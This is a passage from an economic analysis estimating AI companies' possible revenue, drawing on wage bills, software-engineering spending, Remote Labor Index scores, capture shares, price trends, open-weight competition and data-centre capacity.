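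Current spending gives some evidence on the price ratio. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's business product who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. For an employee who earns $80,000 a year, $75 a month is about one cent per dollar of wages. For an American software developer who earns the average of about $144,000, $1,500 a month is 12.5 cents. The heaviest users therefore already pay prices in the range that the table assumes for replacement, although AI is only assisting them.

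The ratio could fall, because Anthropic reports that each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%, and competitors may force it to pass on the savings. But the cost of AI is not yet negligible. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in October 2026 that AI could produce $2.52 trillion of value a year in selected tasks where it is cost-effective. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports that if AI cost 30% more, that value would fall by a third, to $1.67 trillion. If AI's running costs were tiny compared with the value of the work, a 30% increase would hardly change the estimate.

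### The critics of the market figure

Before Anthropic published its $30 trillion figure, Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called it absurd because the entire US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. Dina makes a similar comparison with the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, which together earned $2.4 trillion in 2025.

Hickey's comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's market is the whole world, whose economy is almost four times as large as that of the United States. Comparing the figure with technology revenue doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic expects to replace labour, and employers spend far more on labour than on software. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, gave Nolan the best defence of the approach, arguing that if a product replaces human work from start to finish, its market is the labour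 market for that work. He also expects professional investors to treat the total as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products.

The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus doubts that Anthropic will win the work even if the market exists. In *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (2026), he points to Thomson Reuters, which wanted to rely less on Claude and built its own model from Alibaba's free Qwen model. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (2026), published in November, he adds that the largest projections assumed Anthropic would keep growing as fast as it did in the spring, before growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. Both points weaken the case for Anthropic's shares, but they are less relevant to the substitution scenario, because slower sales growth for today's models doesn't show what buyers would pay for AI that could do a whole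 job.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, objects to how companies use such figures. In his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he calls the total addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. He describes the $22 trillion that bankers estimated for xAI, the AI business inside SpaceX, as "more hallucination than estimate". When Anthropic filed its prospectus, he set out to value the company based on the path he considered most likely (*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, 2026).

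Damodaran also points out that the market for AI is largest in the scenarios where many people lose well-paid jobs. The Decoder's *NYU finance professor Damodaran warns an AI crash could hit harder* quotes him as saying that "half of white-collar workers" would lose their jobs if AI delivered on its promise. The revenue is still possible, but anyone who forecasts several trillion dollars from replacing workers is also forecasting an enormous change in employment, which could change wages and demand.

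The wage bill is still a useful starting point, but taking a small percentage of it doesn't make a forecast cautious. In 2019, Uber told investors that its market was worth $6 trillion a year, counting all travel by private car and public transport. Its revenue in 2025 was about $52 billion, less than 1% of that. One percent of $40 trillion would be $400 billion, about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, but the size of the wage bill is no reason to expect that they will get 1% of it.

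### A full example: software engineering

Software engineering is the best profession to work through, because agents already do much of the coding and buyers already spend heavily on them.

The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, and at $144,000 each they earn about $245 billion a year. If the world's other 28 million or so professional developers earn an average of $35,000, which is a rough guess, their pay comes to about $1 trillion, bringing the worldwide wage bill to about $1.2 trillion. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz valued developers' work at $3 trillion by assuming that each of 30 million developers produces $100,000 of value. That is much too high for a wage bill because most developers work in countries where salaries are lower.

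No company publishes total spending on coding agents, but revenue figures give a rough range. Businesses supply a little over half of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate. If they also supply 85% of Anthropic's $81 billion, the two companies earn about $95 billion a year from businesses. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. At that share, they would spend about $70 billion of the $95 billion. Some of that pays for models inside the products that engineers build, and Ramp's customers include many technology firms, so actual spending on coding agents could be half that. Spending of $35 billion to $70 billion equals 3 to 6 cents for each dollar that developers earn.

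This is plausible given what heavy users pay. At $1,500 a month each, fewer than three million developers would spend $50 billion a year.

If agents did 80% of software engineering, including design, coding, testing and maintenance, they would do work that now costs about $960 billion in wages.

| Price ratio | Revenue if agents do 80% of the work |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | $48 billion |
| 0.125 (what heavy American users pay now) | $120 billion |
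| 0.2 | $192 billion |
| 0.5 | $480 billion |

At 5 cents per dollar of wages, agents could do most of the world's software engineering without bringing in more revenue than they do now. At 20 cents, revenue would be roughly three to five times today's. The highest price is the $18,000 a year that employers pay for the heaviest users. If they paid that for all 30 million developers, revenue would be $540 billion, but this is harder to imagine because $18,000 is half the salary of the average developer outside the United States.

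Many people expect much more revenue than this from the profession that AI has changed most. Replacing today's programmers would not by itself bring in $1 trillion a year at any price in the table, because programmers don't earn enough in total. To reach $1 trillion from software, AI companies would have to sell far more software work than employers buy today, or charge nearly as much as people do for the same work.

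### Why replacement could sell quickly

If an AI system could do everything a new employee does, companies could adopt it without some of the delays that slow other technologies. A company that hires people already has a salary budget, a list of tasks, a way to introduce newcomers and managers who check results, and it could use these for the AI system too.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress*, a December 2025 essay, that AI workers would be easier to take on than people. They could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and share what other copies had learned. Hiring a person is also risky because it is hard to tell in advance who will be good, whereas every copy of a proven model would be equally good. Companies hire people all the time despite these problems, so Patel expected them to adopt AI workers much faster.

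From this he concluded that low revenue was a sign that the models lacked ability. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies earned a tiny fraction of that. He thought people who blamed slow adoption were making excuses for models that couldn't do the job. The models' biggest shortcoming, in his view, was that they don't learn from experience at work as employees do.

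Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with part of this when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. Large companies adopted Claude Code months after start-ups did, even though a programmer can set it up in minutes, because they first had to complete legal, security and purchasing reviews and persuade their managers. Amodei still found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

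Their disagreement affects how soon a forecast should expect revenue to follow ability. If Patel is right, revenue would jump within a year or two of AI reaching the level of a good employee. Amodei expects it to take somewhat longer, but neither expects the decades that electricity took. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has more than quadrupled since Patel wrote, but it is still only about a third of 1% of $40 trillion, so it doesn't yet show who is right.

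AI would probably first replace work that companies already outsource, because a client can switch suppliers without dismissing anyone. Gartner put worldwide spending on IT services at about $1.7 trillion in 2025. If AI took over half of that work at 20 cents for each dollar now spent, clients would pay $170 billion a year for it. This estimate partly overlaps with the example above, because some spending on IT services pays the same programmers.

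Salaries are harder to redirect. An employer's costs rise if it pays for an AI worker and keeps paying the person the AI replaces, and in many countries dismissal requires notice, severance pay or talks with unions. A company could avoid dismissals by replacing only the people who leave. If 15% of its staff left each year, half the posts would open up in a little over four years. That would still be very fast compared with earlier technologies, but slower than the sudden switch Patel's argument suggests.

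Small companies can replace workers with AI faster because they have fewer of them. 第一财经 describes a founder in San Jose who ran a team of 20 two years ago and now gets more done with a core team of two and Claude Code. He attributes only part of the change to agents. His company's payroll has shrunk, but it hasn't reached the substitution scenario, because he spends his time assigning tasks to a dozen agents and checking their results.

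### What could limit revenue

If AI can do most of a job but not all of it, people can become the bottleneck. The effect on revenue then depends on whether the employer can reorganise the remaining work. In the earlier example, an agent does 80% of a lawyer's tasks. If a firm's ten lawyers cost $2 million a year and two of them can handle the remaining work, the firm saves $1.6 million a year in wages. An AI company that charges 20 cents per dollar of wages saved would earn $320,000 a year.

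But if each client wants to deal with a particular lawyer, and each lawyer needs to know a case well enough to argue it, the firm keeps all ten, who either take on more clients or finish earlier. The firm might buy each of them a $50 monthly seat, which would bring the AI company $6,000 a year. Revenue differs more than 50-fold between the two cases, even though the agent has the same ability in both.

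Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models each job as a bundle of tasks. It distinguishes tasks that AI automates from those it only assists and those it leaves unchanged, and it includes new tasks that AI creates. Multiplying a whole wage bill by the share of tasks AI can do assumes that employers can always regroup the remaining tasks into fewer jobs.

Patel's argument partly resolves this problem, because if AI can do everything, no human tasks remain to hold it back. The substitution scenario assumes AI has reached that point, but AI could spend years able to do only 80% or 90% of tasks before it gets there, and revenue in those years would depend on how well employers reorganise.

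Another limit is that someone has to be responsible when the work goes wrong. Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 to check a contract, and one check in 100 misses a mistake that costs the client $200,000. The expected loss is $2,000 per contract, and part of the lawyer's fee pays for taking that risk. An AI company that charged $1,000 for the same check, or 20 cents per dollar of the lawyer's fee, could not afford to cover the expected loss. It would probably refuse liability in its terms of sale, and a cautious client would pay a lawyer to take responsibility for the result.

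Better AI could overcome this. If it missed a costly mistake only once in 1,000 checks, the expected loss would be $200, and the company or an insurer could cover it out of the $1,000. But the law can require a licensed person regardless of the error rate, as it does for company audits and many building plans. Damodaran also expects pressure for rules that preserve human jobs and, in some countries, rules that make employers keep paying the people they replace. Such rules would delay the savings that make AI worth buying.

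Demand may also fail to grow as work becomes cheaper. The formula values the work that people do now, but cheaper work can lead to more of it. Economists measure this with elasticity, which tells us roughly how many percent more customers buy when the price falls by 1%. If agents did all software engineering at a fifth of the present price and elasticity stayed constant at e, customers would buy 5^e times as much, and revenue would be

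$1.2 trillion × 0.2 × 5^e

| Elasticity (e) | Amount of software work bought | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | same as today | $240 billion |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | $540 billion |
| 1 | 5 times | $1.2 trillion |
| 1.5 | 11 times | $2.7 trillion |

AI companies could therefore earn a trillion dollars from software at 20 cents per dollar, but only if customers want several times as much software as they buy now. In Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?*, the economist Noah Smith answers "Probably a lot", though not necessarily the kinds that have made money so far.

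Anthropic's sales are also some evidence that elasticity is high. Armstrong notes that the company's quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut the price of its Opus model in November 2025. But the cut came with a much better model, Opus 4.5, and some of the new sales may have come from rivals, so the effect of the lower price alone is unclear.

Elasticity probably differs a lot between professions. A company that can get software for a fifth of the price might replace spreadsheets and old programs it would otherwise have kept for years, but it needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap accountants become. Applying software's elasticity to all knowledge work would therefore overstate revenue.

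### How close AI is: the Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI can complete paid projects without human help, which is close to the definition of the substitution scenario. It contains 240 projects that freelancers completed in fields such as product design, architecture, video, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

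An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Most failures were obvious, such as missing files, incomplete videos or drawings that didn't match from one view to the next. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score has risen more than 16-fold in 13 months, but AI still fails at most of these projects.

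The 41.3% score is based on projects that come mostly from Upwork, a freelance marketplace where clients spend about $4 billion a year. If AI could do that share of the work on Upwork alone, a price ratio of 0.2 would give revenue of $330 million a year. Applying the same share and price ratio to a $40 trillion wage bill would give $3.3 trillion, which is 10,000 times as much. We can't tell from the score alone which estimate is closer to the truth.

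One reason is that the projects are not a representative sample of professional work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, because they would be hard to test fairly. Each project also starts with a clear brief and ends with files that someone can inspect, whereas an employed engineer or lawyer spends much of the week finding out what the client needs and may work on the same problem for months. But the index also contains a lot of design and video work and relatively little programming, so it may understate what AI can do for software companies.

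The score also gives small and large projects equal weight. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned less than $2,000, or under 1.5%, of the roughly $144,000 that clients had paid for all of them. If agents still succeed mostly at cheaper projects, their share of the money is lower than their share of the projects.

The value of an agent to a client also doesn't rise in proportion to its score, because the client has to check the work and pay a person when the agent fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 and checking the agent's work costs $20. A client who tries the agent first saves $200 each time it succeeds but pays for the check every time. The most the client would pay per attempt is

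success rate × $200 − $20

| Success rate | Most a client would pay per attempt |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | nothing (the client would lose $15 even if the agent were free) |
| 21% | $22 |
| 41.3% | $63 |
| 90% | $160 |

Doubling the score from 21% to 41.3% almost triples what the client would pay. At 2.5%, the agent isn't worth trying at any price. Revenue from replacement could therefore stay near zero while scores rise, then grow quickly once they pass a level that would differ for each kind of work. What the client would pay also depends on the cost of checking. If a client could see immediately whether the work was good, an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time would be worth up to $83 per attempt.

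## How much of the gain the sellers keep

A client might be willing to pay $63 for an agent's attempt at a job, but won't if a rival offers a similar agent for $20. Such competition usually leaves customers with most of the gain from a new technology. In the diffusion scenario, sellers will probably keep 5% to 15% of what AI saves their customers by 2036. In the substitution scenario, they might keep half while only one company's system can do the work, and less than a tenth once free models can do it too.

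These percentages are capture shares. The capture share is the part of the economic gain from AI that its sellers receive as revenue, and it determines the price ratio:

price ratio = saving per dollar of wages × capture share

The saving is what the customer gains before paying for the AI. If AI saves 40 cents of each dollar of wages for the work it assists, and sellers receive a quarter of that saving, the price ratio is 0.10. If AI replaces the worker completely, it saves the whole dollar, so the price ratio equals the capture share.

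### The highest and lowest price

An employer who can hire someone for $80,000 a year has no reason to pay much more for AI that does equal work. Benefits and payroll taxes raise the limit on what the employer would pay, since they bring the cost of that employee to about $110,000 in the United States, but the cost of checking the AI's work lowers it. The limit can also fall over time. If AI puts many accountants out of work, some will accept lower pay, and AI companies will have to compete with them.

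The lowest price a seller can accept for long is the cost of the computing used to serve requests. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) explains that after training, the cost of serving one more request depends on chips, memory and energy, and falls when the servers are busy. Training can cost up to $400 million, but the company has already spent that money, so in a price war it does better to accept any price above the serving cost than to lose the sale.

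A company that keeps developing new models also has to recover their development cost quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) calculate in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a new model repays its development cost only if its run rate reaches about three times that cost within a month of launch. In the diffusion scenario, companies could eventually stop spending on developing better models, and competition could then push prices closer to the serving cost.

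The two limits are far apart. Employers of the heaviest users of coding agents spend about 12.5 cents on the agents for every dollar of wages, and Anthropic spends roughly half its revenue on computing. If that proportion holds for these users, the limits are about 6 cents for computing and a dollar for the wage.

### Dividing a replaced dollar

Suppose AI takes over a job that used to cost a dollar in wages, and the computing costs 5 cents. Epoch AI puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so 3 cents go to the chipmaker and other server suppliers and 2 cents to the cloud firm. The other figures in the table are invented. Each row shows what one party keeps after paying the others.

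| Who keeps it | A single leader | A few close rivals | Free models that match the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 50 cents | 80 cents | 93 cents |
| Application firm | 10 cents | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| AI company | 35 cents | 10 cents | nothing |
| Cloud firm | 2 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Chipmaker and server suppliers | 3 cents | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| **Price the customer pays** | **50 cents** | **20 cents** | **7 cents** |

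A single leader could try to charge 95 cents for work that now costs a dollar, but few employers would reorganise to save 5 cents. It could instead charge customers different prices, closer to the most each would pay. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* points out that nobody can store or resell tokens, so a student who gets a discount can't sell them on to a law firm.

When a few companies compete closely, each can win customers by undercutting the others. Prices stay above cost only because the products differ in quality or because switching takes some effort.

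The last column assumes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are as good as the best closed ones. Any firm with enough servers can then sell the same model, so the price falls close to the cost of computing. The AI company earns nothing from the model itself, though it could rent out servers, as other firms can.

The AI company receives 40 cents in revenue in the first case and 15 in the second, but it keeps 5 cents less in each because it pays that much for computing.

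第一财经 gives another example, in which AI cuts the cost of a job from $100 to $60. The employer might keep $20 of the $40 saved, while the cloud firm and a specialised agent company get $5 each. Competition would return part of the remaining $10 to customers, and the AI company would get the rest.

Cloud firms and chipmakers can take much more than the table assumes when computing is scarce. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to figures that Cape Fear Advisors treat as reported but not filed. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, more than OpenAI's entire revenue of $13.07 billion. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 75% in the year to January 2025.

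The less of the gain sellers keep, the more labour AI also has to replace to produce a given revenue. The investment firm PIMCO estimated in 2025 that $1.2 trillion of yearly AI revenue would require labour's share of US income to fall by 4 percentage points, if lower labour costs were the only benefit. That assumes customers pay AI companies everything they save. If sellers kept only 20% of the saving, customers would have to save $6 trillion for the same revenue, and labour's share would fall by 20 points unless the displaced workers found other jobs.

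### Nordhaus's 2%

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus. He compared productivity growth in US business from 1948 to 2001 with the profits firms earned above a normal return on their capital. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain to society.

Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially keep about 7% of the gain from an innovation as extra profit, and that this profit shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them. If the gain to society lasts forever, the innovators' share of its present value is

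initial share × r ÷ (r + d)

where r is the discount rate and d is the rate at which the extra profit shrinks. A discount rate of about 9% reproduces his result: 7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) = 2.2%.

This 2.2% is the share of the gain that inventors keep as profit, so using it to estimate revenue would greatly understate revenue. Suppose an innovation is worth $1 trillion and its inventors keep 2.2% of that, or $22 billion, as extra profit. If the extra profit is a tenth of their sales, their revenue is $220 billion, or 22% of the gain. According to its 2025 accounts, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion, so it kept none of the gain as profit, but customers still paid it $13 billion.

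The estimate is also an average across the whole economy, including many improvements that nobody could patent or keep secret. Drug companies keep much more of the gain from some of their products. Nordhaus's data end before Google and Meta became large. His estimate is good evidence that customers eventually get most of the gain through imitation, but it is too broad to use as the share that AI companies would keep.

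### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of how fast AI prices have fallen range from 17% a year to 900-fold a year, because they measure different things. Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability. Zhang and colleagues measured the price of a given level of ability across all the models customers used.

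| What fell in price | Decline |
|---|---|
| Reaching a fixed score on a test (Epoch AI) | 9-fold to 900-fold a year |
| The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 (Demirer and colleagues) | 1,000-fold in two years |
| A given level of ability, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% a year |
| The average price customers paid per token (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% a year |

Prices have fallen most for abilities that most customers no longer want. A company that paid for GPT-4 in 2023 has usually moved to a better model at a similar price, so the average price customers pay has fallen much less than the price of a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI also warned that the fastest declines it found were recent and might not last.

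Sellers rarely cut the price of a model they already offer. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks they observed, and that widely used models had price increases as often as cuts. Prices mainly fall when a company releases a new model that does more for the same money. But in the summer of 2026, the three largest AI companies began to compete on price within weeks of each other, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

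Lower prices can come from lower costs or smaller profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that price cuts for open-weight models are more likely to reflect technical progress. Firms that host these models already compete on price, so they have little profit to give up.

In the diffusion scenario, customers can't keep moving to better models, so the average price would start to follow the price of a fixed level of ability. If it fell by only 20% a year, it would be at 11% of today's level after ten years, and customers would have to use about nine times as much AI for revenue to stay the same.

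### How much more customers buy

Cutting prices raises sellers' revenue only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. If it is 0.7, halving the price increases use by 62%, and revenue falls by 19%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how use responds to price by comparing firms that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A 1% price cut brought a host about 1.1% more use. But some of that increase came from customers leaving other hosts, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Total use must therefore respond less to price, so an immediate price cut across the market probably reduces revenue.

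Zhang and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model by comparing models with different prices. They point out that this is too low if companies set prices to maximise profit, because a company facing that elasticity could earn more by raising its price. Better models often cost more and attract customers for reasons the data don't capture, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Their other methods gave values up to about 2.

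Customers may respond more to lower prices over several years, since they need time to find new uses and build products. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, but models improved greatly and the marketplace gained many customers over the same period. So this growth doesn't show how customers would respond to lower prices alone, which is the response that matters in the diffusion scenario.

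### How far behind free models are

Open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of overall ability between January and May 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It was larger in cyberattack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute put that gap at four to seven months in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

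Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score more than its usefulness.

Customers also seem to think closed models are better than their scores suggest. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability. Yet in December 2025 they supplied only 25% of the tokens used on OpenRouter, down from 45% in August. If closed models cost ten times as much per token on average, open-weight models received about 3% of the spending. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests miss some differences in quality, and that customers care about privacy, brand and support.

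Low prices therefore haven't been enough for open-weight models to win most customers while closed models keep improving. If closed models stopped improving, open-weight models could match them within a year, and the other advantages of closed models would have to justify the whole difference in price.

### What AI companies earn on each dollar

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic received less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that this rose to about $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. It fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, and Nolan reports that the company returned to an operating loss. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had earned an adjusted operating margin of 10%, a measure that leaves out some large costs, such as paying staff in shares.

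Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter. Zhang and colleagues use a median of 73% for AI models and consider values from 40% to 80%. Margins in the upper part of that range would be typical for software companies, but 44% would mean that serving customers is still expensive.

Sellers can have high margins and still keep only a small share of the gain. Employers spend roughly 3 to 6 cents on coding agents for each dollar that developers earn. If the agents save a fifth of developers' labour costs (an assumed figure), sellers receive 15% to 30% of the gain. If the agents save two-fifths, sellers receive only 7.5% to 15%, even though their revenue and margins are the same.

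### Why AI companies might keep more than past innovators

Very few companies can build the best models. OpenRouter listed 10 developers of closed models in both April and December 2025, while the number of open-weight developers grew to 75. Large companies can also serve each request more cheaply, because they can process many requests at once and keep their servers busy.

Some customers will pay much more for a slightly more capable model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another, at the same price, gets about 15 times as much use. A small advantage matters most in programming, where it can save hours of correcting mistakes.

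A shortage of computing power also helps keep prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A company whose servers are full gains nothing by cutting prices to attract more customers, and rivals whose servers are also full can't take the customers it has.

A company could also use its best AI to develop the next one, and so move further ahead. Earlier innovators rarely had a product that could do this. Even if the company's lead in time stayed constant, faster progress would make that lead worth more. For example, if open-weight models stay four months behind while progress doubles in speed, the difference in ability doubles.

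### Why they might keep less

Customers can leave easily. On OpenRouter, a developer can switch models by changing one line of code. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of what it loses.

In Demirer and colleagues' data, a new model looks like less of a threat to rival companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, almost all the customers it gained came from Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That comparison covers only the 20 days after the launch, and rivals had the rest of the year to catch up. Most business customers on Microsoft's cloud did nearly all their work with one model, so companies don't constantly move each job to the cheapest seller. OpenRouter's customers probably switch more than large companies with long contracts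 do.

A company can keep its customers by releasing better models itself, so its lead over other developers lasts longer than any single model. That lead still shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, whereas Nordhaus estimated that extra profits shrink by only 20% a year. In his formula, a decline of 45% a year would lower the innovators' long-run share of the gain from 2.2% to 1.2%, unless they kept more at the start.

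Copying an AI model also costs less than developing the original. In a method called distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the answers of a large one. The imitator doesn't have to repeat all the research behind the large model, so it can charge less for the small one.

Regulation could lower the capture share further. If every business came to depend on one or two AI companies, governments might cap their prices or force them to give rivals access, as they have done with telephone and electricity companies. Expensive safety tests, or limits on releasing open-weight models, could instead raise the share, because they would protect the largest companies from competition.

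### Why better AI can cost less

A customer will pay no more for the best system than the price of the next-best one plus whatever the difference in quality is worth. This limit can fall even while both systems improve.

Suppose a person charges $100 for a job. The leading AI system can do it, but the customer has to spend $20 correcting the result. A rival's system costs $5 and needs $70 of corrections. The leader can charge up to $55, which is the rival's $5 price plus the $50 the customer saves on corrections.

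Both systems then improve, so that the leader's work needs $5 of corrections and the rival's needs $10. The rival still charges $5. The leader's system now saves the customer $95 instead of $80, before subtracting its price. But the leader can charge at most $10, which is the rival's $5 price plus the $5 the customer saves on corrections by choosing the leader.

Customers already behave this way in work where a cheaper model is good enough. Demirer and colleagues found that people used much less capable models for translation and role-play than for programming. Prices also had little connection with wages. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, although lawyers earn far more than most people who write web pages. The legal requests may have been simple, but users still paid a price set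 by competition between models, far below a lawyer's fee.

The leader can avoid this by moving to harder work that its rivals can't yet do. If only one company's AI system can run a drug trial, that company could charge a lot for that work, even if every company's system can do accounting.

### The capture share in each scenario

The next table applies the capture shares from the divided dollar to two levels of saving. In the diffusion scenario, AI saves 40 cents of each dollar of wages for the work it assists. In the substitution scenario, it saves 95 cents rather than the full dollar, because the customer still spends a little on inspecting the work.

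| Competition | Capture share | Price ratio, diffusion | Price ratio, substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single leader | 50% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| A few close rivals | 20% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Free models that match the best | 7% | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Competition affects the price ratio more than ability does. The ratio is 2.4 times as high when AI replaces professionals as when it assists them, but 7 times as high with a single leader as with free models. If free models can replace professionals, the companies selling those models earn less per dollar of wages than a few close rivals earn today for assisting professionals.

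In the diffusion scenario, the market is likely to move from a few close rivals toward free models that match the best, because open-weight models trail by only four to ten months and closed models would not improve for ten years. AI companies would keep some advantage from well-designed products, customers' trust and access to customers' data, so a capture share of 5% to 15% by 2036 seems reasonable. The earlier task-based estimate assumed a share of 10% to 30% of a $4.8 trillion saving. With 5% to 15%, customers would spend $240 billion to $720 billion a year.

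The share of the gain that sellers keep is harder to predict if AI replaces skilled professionals, because it depends on how long the first company stays ahead. In its first year, that company might charge 48 cents for work that would cost a dollar in wages, but most employers would still be signing contracts and reorganising their work. If rivals matched its systems before most employers started buying, nearly all the work would sell at lower prices. To earn several trillion dollars from replacing professionals, AI companies would need either a lead that lasts for years or a steady supply of valuable work that only the newest systems can do.

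## Whether there is enough computing capacity

AI models run on chips and electricity, so a company whose servers are full can't sell more work, however many customers want it. In any year,

maximum revenue = computing capacity × share that serves customers × revenue per unit of serving capacity

At today's revenue per unit of computing capacity, the data centres likely to be running in 2030 could bring in roughly $600 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. That is enough for the diffusion scenario, in which customers might spend $240 billion to $720 billion a year by 2036. To earn several trillion dollars from replacing professionals, AI companies would have to earn much more from each data centre than they do now.

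### Revenue per dollar of computing

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest figures. The numbers for early 2026 come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the other computing costs come from Sacra.

| Period | Spending on computing | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $4.4 billion | $2.6 billion | $0.58 |
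| January to June 2026 | $8.9 billion | $16.3 billion | $1.82 |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

From one year to the next, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months grew 13-fold while its computing costs grew only 4.3-fold, so revenue per dollar of computing tripled. That ratio fell in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices.

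These ratios cover all of Anthropic's computing, including what it uses for research and for training new models. The company doesn't publish the split, but in the first nine months of 2025 it spent $1.8 billion more on computing than it received in revenue. Unless it was selling its services below cost, at least two-fifths of that computing must have gone to research and training.

For the third quarter of 2026, the share depends on the gross margin. At 73%, the median that Zhang and colleagues use for AI models, the direct costs of $17 billion in sales would be $4.6 billion, or just under half of the computing bill. At 80%, they would be a third. A margin of 40% would imply direct costs of $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. Direct costs also include non-computing expenses, such as the cut that cloud firms take, so the true share could be lower. Half is a reasonable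 working assumption.

If half of the computing already serves customers, switching the rest from research to serving customers could at most double revenue. A further tripling of revenue per dollar would have to come from higher prices, fuller use of servers or more efficient models. In the diffusion scenario, where models stop improving, companies could switch most of their research computing to customers and serve far more of them without buying more chips.

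### Revenue per gigawatt

Companies usually give the size of their data centres in gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity this way over several years. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.

Epoch AI also converted the capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The run rates below are the combined figures from You and Bye minus Anthropic's share.

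| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | H100-equivalents | Run rate | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $19,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $5.5 billion | $9 billion | $14,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | $21 billion | $11 billion | $12,000 |

OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt barely changed in two years, even though newer chips did much more computing with the same power. Either customers got the extra computing through lower prices and free use, or OpenAI used it for research. The capacity figures are rounded, so changes of about a billion dollars per gigawatt mean little.

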